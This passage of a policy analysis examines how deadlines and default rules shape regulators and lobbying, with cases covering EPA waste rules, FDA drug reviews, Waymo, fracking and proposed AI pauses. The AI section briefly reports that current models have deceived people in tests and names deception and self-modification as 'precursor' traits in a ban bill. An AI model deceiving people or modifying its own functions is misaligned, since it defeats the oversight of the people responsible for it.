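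Congress's auditors at GAO listed 76 deadlines in the 1984 law, eight of them with hammers, in *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988). By April 1988 EPA had met three of the four hammer deadlines that had come due and 24 of the 61 others that had come due, or about 39%. Four deadlines are a very small sample. If EPA had also had a 39% chance of meeting each hammer deadline, it would still have met at least three of the four about 17% of the time. The full schedule through 1990 is stronger evidence.

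### What the speed cost

EPA's last rule shows how a hard deadline can lower quality. Many wastes are legally hazardous because they catch fire easily, corrode metal or react violently. Adding water can remove that property while leaving toxic chemicals in the waste. In its proposal, EPA generally discouraged dilution and warned of these problems, but the final rule allowed it for most such wastes. In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, the environmental lawyer Needleman (1994) attributes the change to lack of time and the pressure of the hammers.

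Environmental groups, waste treatment companies and industry all sued. In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected industry's claim that EPA had demanded too much treatment. But it struck down the dilution standard for some wastes, because EPA had conceded that dilution left dangerous chemicals in some and had not shown that it was adequate for others. The court also sent back the standards for lead and chromium because EPA's data did not appear to support its conclusions. EPA issued interim replacement standards for ignitable and corrosive wastes in May 1993, eight months after the ruling.

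The hammer also made flawed standards harder to correct. Needleman explains that if a court struck down a treatment standard at once, the automatic ban could take effect and leave companies with no legal way to dispose of the waste. If the court sent the standard back for revision, the old one could stay in force in the meantime. The court's 1992 opinion did not make clear which it had done for some of the standards, and EPA asked for clarification without success.

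The courts had also faulted EPA's earlier rules. For solvents and dioxins, the agency had proposed to combine limits based on health risk with limits based on the best available treatment. Ten months later it dropped the health limits after objections from eleven members of Congress and others. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1989), the D.C. Circuit held that the rule was lawful but that EPA's justification was "fatally flawed", and gave the agency 90 days to explain itself or withdraw the rule. Haste may have contributed, but the judges objected to EPA's reasoning. In another case, the court struck down an exemption in the 1988 rule for residue from zinc smelters.

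At least three of the five rules lost some part in court. It is hard to judge how bad that record is, because companies and campaigners often challenge major environmental rules, and there is no comparable set of waste rules that EPA wrote on time without a hammer. Most of the programme survived, and EPA had said from the start that it would revise the standards as new data arrived.

Work without a deadline also suffered. GAO reported that about 2,500 treatment, storage and disposal sites, half the total, might need cleaning up. EPA had given priority to its statutory deadlines, had set no cleanup goals, and had not fully started a cleanup programme. Contamination may have worsened in the meantime. An agency facing a hammer provision may finish the task with the deadline by neglecting another that matters as much.

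The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar experience with food labels. In 1990 Congress gave it 24 months to finish new labelling rules, after which its draft rules would automatically become binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* summarises a case study in which the law professor Elizabeth Magill found that the FDA substantially met this deadline, though it habitually missed others. But it neglected other duties, passed decisions to lower-level staff, and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

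### Why EPA finished and Washington's department did not

Under the waste law, companies could legally bury many wastes until 8 May 1990, but after that date only if EPA had set a standard. In Washington, companies could not run commercial driverless taxi services before or after 1 October 2022, when the transportation department's report was due.

Companies with waste to bury also could not easily wait. They put nearly 25 million tons a year of the wastes covered by the last rule into the ground. Congress had banned them from storing restricted waste except to accumulate enough for proper treatment or disposal, so they could not stockpile it until EPA was ready. A factory without a legal outlet might have had to cut production. Waymo, by contrast, had no Washington taxi business to lose. Delay cost it future income, but no passengers lost a service and no local workers lost their jobs.

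These companies could press EPA through trade associations for chemical makers, oil companies and electric utilities, which commented on the rules and took part in the lawsuits. Porter (1986), then head of EPA's waste programme, described the automatic rules as typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal ones, so even a strict treatment standard was usually better for industry than none. Waste treatment companies also wanted standards. Chemical Waste Management, for example, owned an incinerator in Texas, and a rule that required burning would bring it customers. The two groups fought over what the standards should demand, but neither would have gained much if EPA had produced none.

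How much this pressure sped EPA up is partly a matter of inference, because the companies' lawsuits concerned the content of the rules more than their timing. EPA's task was also easier to finish. Congress had already largely decided that burying waste was not safe, so EPA had to find out how clean the best existing treatment could make each waste, and for many wastes it could use known results from incinerators. Officials can always find another reason to keep studying questions like those given to Washington's department, which had to recommend how a city should accommodate a new kind of vehicle, and to New York's health officials, who had to judge whether fracking was safe enough.

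The law also let EPA issue a standard on time but delay compliance for up to two years if the country lacked the equipment to treat the waste. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990) gave nearly everyone three more months to comply, and some companies until May 1992. Contaminated soils were among the wastes with the longer extension, and companies told EPA that treatment capacity for them would still be short when it ended. EPA's record of meeting deadlines therefore partly reflects rules that had not yet taken effect. But the extensions could apply only once EPA had issued the rules, so they gave it no reason to leave the work undone.

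### Deadlines across government

Most deadlines for American agencies carry no penalty for missing them. In *Deadlines in administrative law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) used data on federal rulemaking to study how agencies respond to deadlines. As the Congressional Research Service reports their figures, about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. The average rule took 511 days, and a deadline shortened that by about 100 days, but agencies met the deadline in only 27% of cases. Deadlines without a penalty seem to make agencies give a task priority, but usually not enough to finish it on time.

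Gersen and O'Connell also found that agencies with deadlines more often issued "interim final" rules, which skip the usual step of asking for public comments first. Courts often excuse this when the deadline is tight, so part of the time saved may come from hearing fewer objections.

A later think tank study of 20 years of laws found that agencies did slightly better, missing about 1,400 of 2,684 deadlines with specific dates (52%), according to R Street's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*. When a court sets the deadline, agencies meet it almost 80% of the time, according to R Street's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*. The groups that brought the lawsuit often monitor compliance, whereas nobody has the legal right to sue over many deadlines set by Congress. Court deadlines may also be easier to meet because an agency can negotiate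 them after it has begun the work, as EPA did for its newly listed wastes.

Drug approval gives some evidence on whether a deadline harms the decision itself. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so the default is prohibition. Since 1992 companies have paid fees to speed up reviews, and the FDA has committed to deciding most applications by set dates. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before these dates. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

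- The odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high.
- The odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high.
- The odds that the manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high.

The estimates are imprecise because safety withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or enormous. FDA staff disputed the analysis in the same journal later that year. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that the deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. Alternatively, difficult applications may take reviewers all the time they have, in which case drugs approved just before a deadline would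 have had more problems anyway.

The FDA case also complicates the idea that only incumbents have leverage. Companies with unapproved drugs are waiting to enter a market, as Waymo was in Washington, but the FDA usually gives them an answer. They pay for part of the review, and Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, so the agency has reason to keep its promises. Waymo had no similar leverage over Washington's transportation department.

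### Selection, small numbers and scoring

A legislature that is worried about a technology is more likely to make continued prohibition the default, and also more likely to keep the ban whatever a study finds. If bans with this default last longer, the worry may be the cause rather than the default.

Deadlines have the same problem. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed from 1995 to 2014, shows that Congress sets more rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. An agency may then act quickly because the administration agrees with Congress, even without a deadline. The bias can also run the other way. Congress wrote hammers into the waste law because it thought EPA was too slow, so the rules with hammers may be ones EPA would otherwise have neglected. In that case, EPA's record understates how much the hammers helped.

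There are also few cases, and the two American fracking cases were not independent. Only two of the nine studies in the table were done under moratoriums set to lapse into permission, and one was the most thorough of the nine while the other had the least substance.

Study quality is hard to score. Punctuality is easy to measure, but a late report can be better than a prompt one. New field data are a good sign, but a careful review may be the right choice when other countries have long experience of the technology. A decision that goes against a study's findings may reflect concerns the researchers were never asked about, rather than flaws in the study. Judges in the waste cases checked whether EPA had followed the law and given good reasons, which only partly shows whether its standards protected anyone.

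The best test of a study would be whether its conclusions turned out to be right. The drug studies come closest to allowing this, because patients take approved drugs and doctors report the harm. Where officials keep a ban, nobody finds out how the technology would have performed. Officials in Maryland and New York disagreed about fracking, but neither state has the wells that would show who was right.

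## How much lobbying followed

Companies rarely controlled the studies that delayed their entry into a market, but they could lobby the people who would decide. Records of their spending are incomplete because each state and city sets its own rules on what lobbyists must disclose. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has lobbied in both Washington, D.C., which bars driverless service, and San Francisco, which has had it for years.

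### One company in two cities

By early 2026 Waymo was paying two outside firms in Washington $10,000 a month each, according to Axios' *Scoop*. At that rate, the two would cost $240,000 a year. David Catania, a former council member, had started one of them. Waymo's list of lobbyists also included eight of its own current or former officials, a third firm and a veteran city lobbyist. The company also encouraged its supporters to write to city hall.

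Mission Local, a news site, found in San Francisco's records that Waymo's spending on lobbying the city fell from $129,659 in 2024 to $90,605 in 2025. By these figures, Waymo spends more on lobbying where the law still bars it from operating.

Waymo lobbied San Francisco more in 2025, though it spent less. Lobbyists there must report every call, email or meeting with an official about policy. Waymo's contacts rose by 79% to 678, more than any other firm's and about a sixth of the city's total. Spending fell because the company relied more on its own staff, who cost less than outside lobbyists. The cost per contact fell from roughly $340 to $130.

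More than 70% of those contacts concerned the city's airport, and over 410 were with the airport's director. Waymo lobbied hardest over the airport because it could already drive almost anywhere else in San Francisco, while airport service was prohibited by default until the city gave permission. In January 2026 the city let Waymo carry paying passengers there.

Other differences make the two cities hard to compare. The Washington figure is a monthly fee to two firms and leaves out Waymo's own staff, while the San Francisco figure is a year's reported spending. California's state agencies license robotaxis, so the most important lobbying there would not appear in San Francisco's records. Waymo also raised $16 billion in February 2026 and was expanding across the country, so its spending in Washington would probably have increased whether the default was permission or prohibition.

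### Albany and Congress

Waymo spent far more in New York State, which it also wants to enter. It spent $1.1 million on lobbying there in the first half of 2026, the ninth-highest figure in the state, according to Jefferson (2026), *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*. Governor Kathy Hochul had backed a plan to let Waymo in but dropped it early in the legislative session. Uber, the ride-hailing company, spent $10.3 million in the same months, but little of that concerned driverless cars. Nearly all of it went to a successful campaign to change the state's car insurance laws.

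Waymo's federal lobbying spending has also grown quickly. LegiList, a site that republishes lobbying filings, shows $1.74 million in 2024, $2.22 million in 2025 and $930,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Waymo spent more than $1 million between April and June, over twice as much as a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent nearly as much as in all of 2025.

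Washington's local ban probably explains little of this growth. Congress was drafting a bill to renew federal road funding, and Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) describes related legislation that would allow more driverless cars and override state laws requiring a driver in commercial vehicles. Such a law would interest any driverless-vehicle company, but it could also take some decisions away from local officials, which would suit a company tired of waiting for them.

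### The unions and Uber

Labour unions opposed the Washington bill mainly by mobilising members and voters. Teamsters, transit workers and service workers planned a rally outside the council building before the July 2026 hearing, according to Axios' *Waymo says it'll hire hundreds in D.C. if robotaxis are approved* (2026). The same unions had played a large part in Janeese Lewis George's victory in the mayoral primary. The Machinists' union, which represents tens of thousands of rideshare drivers, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, that the bill lacked protection for drivers and the local economy, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. Nobody appears to have published a total for what the unions spent.

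Waymo told Axios that it had committed tens of millions of dollars to service centres and charging sites in two parts of the city, and would hire technicians and cleaners if the council approved the bill. These commitments do not count as lobbying in disclosure filings, though they were plainly meant to win votes. The company's regional policy chief objected to the bill's cap on fleets but supported its aim of paying to retrain drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer*.

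Uber lobbied against Waymo as well. *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) describes Uber's campaign in Washington and New Jersey for a "hybrid network" rule requiring any robotaxi service to offer human drivers on the same platform. One New Jersey draft would have required humans to handle 85% of rides for three years. A rule like this would cost Uber much less than it would cost Waymo, because Uber already has the drivers. A ban on driverless service gives Uber time to argue for such terms.

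In San Francisco, where Waymo already operates, the Teamsters outspent Waymo on city lobbying in 2025 and more than doubled their contacts with officials. Their spokesperson compared this to the Sierra Club's response to an oil company's plan to build a refinery. Each side's lobbying provokes the other's, so it is hard to attribute either amount to the default.

### Fracking in Maryland and New York

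The American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's main trade association, spent more than $1.4 million on lobbying in Maryland between November 2016 and April 2017. That was more than any other organisation spent, according to Maryland Matters' *Another Lucrative Session for Maryland Lobbyists*, which used state ethics commission figures. The hospital association came second with almost $500,000, according to the Associated Press' *Md. Energy Lobbyists Spent Big But Failed to Win on Fracking*.

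In 2016, when the moratorium was due to lapse into permission, the Institute was not on the commission's list of employers that spent at least $50,000 on lobbying. In 2017, when legislators were about to replace the moratorium with a permanent ban, it spent more than any other employer. Common Cause (2017), a campaign group that tracks money in politics, attributed the increase to radio and print advertisements against the bill to ban fracking. Its comparison goes back only one year, so it does not cover 2015, when the legislature adopted the moratorium.

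New York's drillers spent more than $3.2 million lobbying the state government between the start of 2010 and November 2011, according to a New York Times review of public records quoted in DeSmog's *To Understand What's Happening with Fracking Decisions in New York* (2011). The industry also gave over $430,000 to candidates and parties, including more than $106,000 to Governor Andrew Cuomo. The state's environmental review was under way at the time.

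Campaigners' totals are much higher than the Times figure, which works out to well under $2 million a year. The headline of GDACC's *Deep Drilling, Deep Pockets in NYS*, on an activist site, gives $64.3 million for fracking's supporters from 2007 to 2013, or over $9 million a year. The larger total probably includes companies and spending that the newspaper left out. It comes from a report by the New York branch of Common Cause, which found that fracking's supporters had outspent opponents nine to one, according to the New York State Senate's *Report Shows Heavy Lobbying Efforts, Campaign Contributions by Pro-Fracking Interests*.

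There are no comparable figures for California's ban on facial recognition with police body cameras. Organisations that hire lobbyists in California report their total spending and the bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each. Police associations lobby on dozens of bills a year, so it would be hard to tell from their totals how much they spent on this one. Nobody appears to have published totals for the school bans in New York and Colorado either.

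The figures that exist can be put on a monthly basis:

| Place | Default | Who spent | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, fracking | Permission | American Petroleum Institute | November 2016 – April 2017 | $233,000 |
| New York, fracking | Prohibition | Gas drilling companies | January 2010 – November 2011 | $139,000 |
| New York State, driverless taxis | Prohibition | Waymo | January – June 2026 | $183,000 |
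| Washington, D.C., driverless taxis | Prohibition | Waymo, two outside firms only | Early 2026 | $20,000 |
| San Francisco, driverless taxis | Service already legal | Waymo, city lobbying only | 2025 | $7,600 |

The amounts depend heavily on what each place counts as lobbying. Maryland's total includes advertising and covers the months when the legislature sits. The Institute's monthly average would have been lower over a full year. These five rows show no pattern by whether the default was permission or continued prohibition.

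The larger spender did not reliably win. A watchdog told Jefferson that the side that spends most, and earliest, tends to keep winning in Albany, and Uber's insurance campaign fits that pattern. But the gas industry outspent its opponents in New York and lost. It also lost in Maryland, where it spent more than any other group spent on any issue.

### Can a deadline raise money for legislators?

Some scholars suspect that legislators like expiry dates because the dates bring in contributions. The economist and lawyer Fred McChesney set out the underlying argument in *Money for Nothing* (1997). A legislator proposes a tax or restriction that would cost an industry money, firms make contributions to stop it, and the legislator lets the bill die. McChesney called this rent extraction, where a rent is income beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. The legislator can revive the threat in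 the next session and collect again.

Kysar applied this to tax breaks that expire. To threaten a permanent tax break, a legislator has to introduce a bill and persuade firms that it might pass. If the break has an end date, the threat is already in the law, and the legislator need only seem unsure about renewing the break. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, renewed it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent only in 2015.

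When a tax break lapses, the losers are the companies that were using it, which are few, organised and rich enough to pay. When a moratorium lapses into permission, companies gain and the losers are residents, workers or people who fear the technology, who can offer legislators votes but seldom much money. A legislator seeking contributions would do better to threaten the companies with an extension, but even then they would be defending profits they had not yet earned. Rent extraction should therefore be weaker for moratoria than for tax breaks, except where a ban protects a wealthy business from competition. Uber's campaign against driverless rivals suggests that such a business will pay for that protection.

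Repeated deadlines may not raise total lobbying spending, even for tax breaks. Suppose a break saves an industry $10 million a year, the industry discounts the future at 10% a year, and it will spend 5% of a law's value lobbying for it. A permanent break is worth $110 million, so the industry spends $5.5 million once. A two-year break is worth about $19.1 million, so the industry spends about $950,000 every two years. Discounted at the same rate, those payments also add up to $5.5 million.

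Kysar's side can answer that the 5% would change. Firms know that a later legislature can repeal a "permanent" law, so they may pay less than its full value up front, whereas paying in instalments lets both sides keep the bargain going. Firms also pay lobbyists to make the same case again at each renewal, so lobbyists have no reason to want renewals to end.

However, a threat that legislators never carry out should lose its force. The Archbridge Institute says that agencies facing expiry learned how to survive their reviews, which then became routine, and that the economic gains associated with these laws tapered off about five years after adoption. Baugus and Bose suggest that legislators want influence rather than money, since part-time legislatures know less than the executive branch and the power to let an agency expire helps them shape what it does.

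There is little direct evidence on money. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) examined a one-time tax holiday Congress passed in 2004 for profits that American companies brought home from abroad. They compared what companies spent lobbying for it with what those companies saved, and calculated a return of more than $220 for every dollar spent. The companies would not have kept so much if legislators and lobbyists were extracting most of the value of temporary tax breaks. But the calculation doesn't show that the lobbying caused the holiday, and it leaves out campaign contributions, which are central to McChesney's argument.

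William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra (2014), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, come closer to testing the effect of an expiry date. Congress had temporarily raised the yearly limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, to 195,000. The increase expired, and the limit fell back to 65,000 for the 2004 fiscal year. Using American firms' lobbying records from 1998 to 2006, they found that firms dependent on these visas began lobbying on immigration. Most of those firms were already lobbying on other subjects, and Kerr and colleagues attribute the small number of newcomers to the upfront cost of starting to lobby.

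On this evidence, an expiry date changes what established lobbyists work on more than it attracts new ones. The Maryland campaign is a partial exception, because the Petroleum Institute was absent from the state's list one year and at the top the next, although it had long lobbied elsewhere.

### When people lobbied, and whom

The default should affect the timing and target of lobbying more clearly than the amount. As an expiry date approaches, lobbying should concentrate on the legislators who could extend the ban. If the ban continues by default, lobbying should spread over years and focus on the agency that can lift it and on whoever writes the study.

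Maryland fits the first prediction well. Both sides campaigned hardest in the last legislative session before the moratorium was due to end, and both tried to influence legislators, directly or through advertising and rallies. In Colorado, too, the schools, the trade body and the civil liberties groups argued over the facial recognition ban at hearings a few months before it expired. However, the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the bill. The Petroleum Institute was responding to a proposed ban, and it might have spent as much against the same bill in a year with no deadline, if the bill had looked likely to pass.

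New York's fracking review fits the prediction about a continuing ban less well. Spending did spread over several years. *Deep Drilling, Deep Pockets* (Lerner, Keeley and Bitetti, 2010) documented the gas industry's lobbying two years into the review, and the later Common Cause total runs to 2013. But the companies' efforts extended beyond the environmental department. A later part of the same series, described by Common Cause/NY, compares spending by groups for and against a moratorium, which shows that they were also fighting over what the legislature might do. The industry contributed to lawmakers and to the governor, who appointed the officials running the review.

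In San Francisco, Waymo focused on the official who could approve its request, with 410 contacts with the airport's director. In Washington it concentrated on the council, even though the transportation department owed the overdue report and would issue the permits. This made sense because Allen could drop his demand for the report much faster than a company could get the department to finish it.

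Waymo's lobbying in Washington was also uneven over time. The report was due in October 2022, but the reported surge in lobbying came more than three years later, after the company had put test cars on the streets and raised new money. A continuing ban seems to let companies choose when to lobby, and they do so when they have a product ready to sell.

A continuing ban also makes the opponents' job easier. In Massachusetts, the governor's office planned to legalise driverless ride services through a provision in an economic development bill. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, objected with other labour leaders at a meeting with a state official. The governor's office dropped the provision, so the union didn't have to win a vote in either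 chamber.

Opponents in that position can also ask for a study. In Boston, the Teamsters have campaigned for the ordinance that would require one, according to LaborPress' *Teamsters, Labor United Against Waymo Demand Passage of Robotaxi Ordinance in Boston*, although in theory the companies should be the ones lobbying over the study.

Switzerland's repeated extensions of its ban on growing GM crops are the best test of whether deadlines attract money. The extensions grew from three years to five, but legislators who wanted to keep collecting money from seed companies or farmers would have chosen short ones.

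Swiss law does not require lobbyists to disclose their spending, so companies may have lobbied quietly before each vote. Still, the public dispute during the fourth extension was more about whether the ban should cover gene-edited plants than about whether it should lapse.

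## What AI pause proposals say about how the pause ends

No government has yet paused the training of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, so nobody has tested how such a pause would end. Campaigners have proposed pauses in open letters, researchers in draft treaties, and senators in bills, and some AI companies have promised to stop at certain points. Most of these texts are far clearer about what would stop than about how it would restart.

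### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to every AI lab. More than a thousand people signed it, including Elon Musk. They asked the labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request did not cover other AI research or products already on sale.

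The signatories expected labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce. Systems that followed the protocols were supposed to be safe beyond reasonable doubt, the same standard IUCN members set for genetically modified organisms in 2004.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" set a minimum length of six months for the pause and no maximum. A lab could have read it as permission to resume after six months, or as a duty to wait until the shared safety protocols were ready. Because the pause was voluntary, each lab would have decided for itself, so the default in practice was permission. The letter gave no length for the moratorium that governments were to impose if labs did not pause quickly.

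The wording was never applied, because no major lab paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not endorse the letter. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were up. By late September there were no shared protocols. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November. The letter may have helped bring about both, but neither stopped anyone from training a larger model.

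*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the letter had been premature because the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive people. That is a fair point about the danger at the time, but a weaker objection to starting work on the protocols, which evidently take longer than six months to write.

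### The 2025 statement

The same institute organised a shorter appeal in October 2025, this time with no end date. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full one-sentence text, under which the prohibition would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

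The statement would keep the prohibition in place by default until two conditions are met, but it doesn't name anyone to decide whether they have been met or how many scientists must agree. It also doesn't ask for a study. The signatories could have pointed to the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations had set up two months earlier. England's fracking moratorium had a similarly vague condition, "compelling new evidence", but a minister clearly had the power to decide whether it had been met.

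Public support is easier to measure than scientific consensus, though poll results depend on the question asked. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. But agreement that superintelligence should wait for public support doesn't show what would earn that support. San Francisco's residents warmed to robotaxis only after the cars were on their streets. People would have to judge superintelligence before anyone had built it, so the second condition, public support, is harder to meet than it looks.

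A government that adopted the statement would have to fill these gaps, and whoever it chose as judge would decide when the ban ended.

### Draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. The limits would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. The institute presents the text as an example for governments to negotiate over, and calls many of its numbers guesses that need more study.

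An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development by banning systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

It would be up to governments to lift either ban. Under general treaty law, members can end a treaty by unanimous consent or as its text provides. The Chemical Weapons Convention has unlimited duration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference 25 years after it came into force to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period, and its members made it indefinite in 1995. Both treaties also let a single country leave after giving notice, as North Korea said it was doing with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A treaty ban on AI with the same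 provision could therefore end for one country while it continued for the rest.

A limit on computing power can also end gradually. The institute's drafters expect that details such as thresholds might be settled outside the treaty, as nuclear inspectors negotiate their procedures with each country separately. Whoever set the threshold could then raise it each year until it no longer restricted anyone, without a vote to end the ban. Being able to lower the threshold would also be useful, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

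No government has adopted either draft.

### A moratorium that only Congress could end

The most explicit end clause is in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed one or more laws meeting a long list of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
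- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities affected.

Even then the moratorium would continue unless one of those laws "expressly terminates" it. Without this requirement, a company might have argued in court that several separate laws had together met the conditions and ended the ban by implication.

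The conditions have less legal force than they appear to, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could ignore the list and end the moratorium with a single sentence. But the clause does settle who must act to end it, which is both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber if the president refuses. This is the three-body calculation from the theory, and the Senate's rules usually require 60 votes out of 100 as well.

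The bill's study clause covers only part of what Congress would have to decide. Every quarter the energy secretary would report on each data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages, jobs and finances. These reports would help legislators judge the conditions on data centres, but would include almost nothing about whether AI products are safe or about jobs lost elsewhere in the economy. The bill does not tie the end of the moratorium to the reports or call for a final report.

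Companies could keep using data centres they already run, but could not upgrade them. A long moratorium might benefit these companies, probably against the wishes of the bill's sponsor, because computing power would become scarcer and their rivals could not build.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It had no cosponsors as of April, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

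### A pause that a new department could end

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further than the data-centre bill and gives a different body the power to end the pause.

The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to the summary, the pause would last until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has set "clear rules and model review processes". The regulator would be a cabinet department advised by a board of experts. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and win final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

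Prohibition would still be the default, but lifting the pause would no longer need a vote in Congress. Using the earlier invented figure of a 60% chance that each body agrees, the House, Senate and president would all agree to lift a ban about 22% of the time, while a single department would lift it 60% of the time.

How long the pause lasted would depend heavily on whether the department wanted it to end. A president who disliked the pause could end it by appointing a secretary to issue thin rules quickly. A secretary who liked the pause could take a long time to write the rules, as Washington's transportation department did with its robotaxi permits. Even a willing department would need a while, because federal rules take well over a year on average and this department would first have to hire its staff. The sponsors have announced no deadline for the rules and no consequence for lateness.

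The permanent ban may cover much of what the pause covers. The sponsors define superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Casar said include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Researchers have seen current models deceive people in tests. On a strict reading, many frontier models would remain illegal even if the department lifted the pause on advanced AI, because only Congress could change the permanent ban.

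The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Their objection is also relevant to how the pause ends, since a country that pauses alone has more reason to end its pause early.

The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) found in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators were pessimistic about every AI bill then before them, including Kennedy's.

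### A study without a pause

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on evaluating advanced AI would not impose a pause, but it does set a deadline for study. The energy secretary would run a testing programme and send Congress a detailed recommendation on federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, according to the text on congress.wiki, a site that republishes federal bills. The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

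Sanders's bills would therefore impose a pause without requiring a report by a fixed date on whether to lift it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires such a report but does not impose a pause. Combining the two would produce something close to the moratoria on fracking and facial recognition.

All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their chances may improve because Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). President Donald Trump could still veto them, and he told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

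Support for a pause has also spread beyond progressives. On 7 December Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan with a background in national security, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building new data centres. She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one created for atomic energy in 1946, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Such a committee would be an obvious candidate to decide when a pause should end, or at least to receive the evidence.

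### Data centres and toys

The closest American governments have come to pausing frontier AI is pausing data centre construction. Most of the local pauses lapse into permission, and New York's statewide pause will do the same by July 2027 unless the governor or legislature acts. Some bills in other states set end dates, while others set open-ended conditions.

In January 2026 Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with built-in AI chatbots, to give regulators time to write rules that protect children. As introduced, the bill would have let toymakers resume sales after four years whether or not the rules were ready. Maryland's legislators had faced the same problem with fracking.

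Legislators can accept an end date on a toy ban more easily because a bad toy can be recalled. Sponsors of frontier AI pauses fear irreversible harm, which is probably why they have avoided end dates.

### What companies have promised

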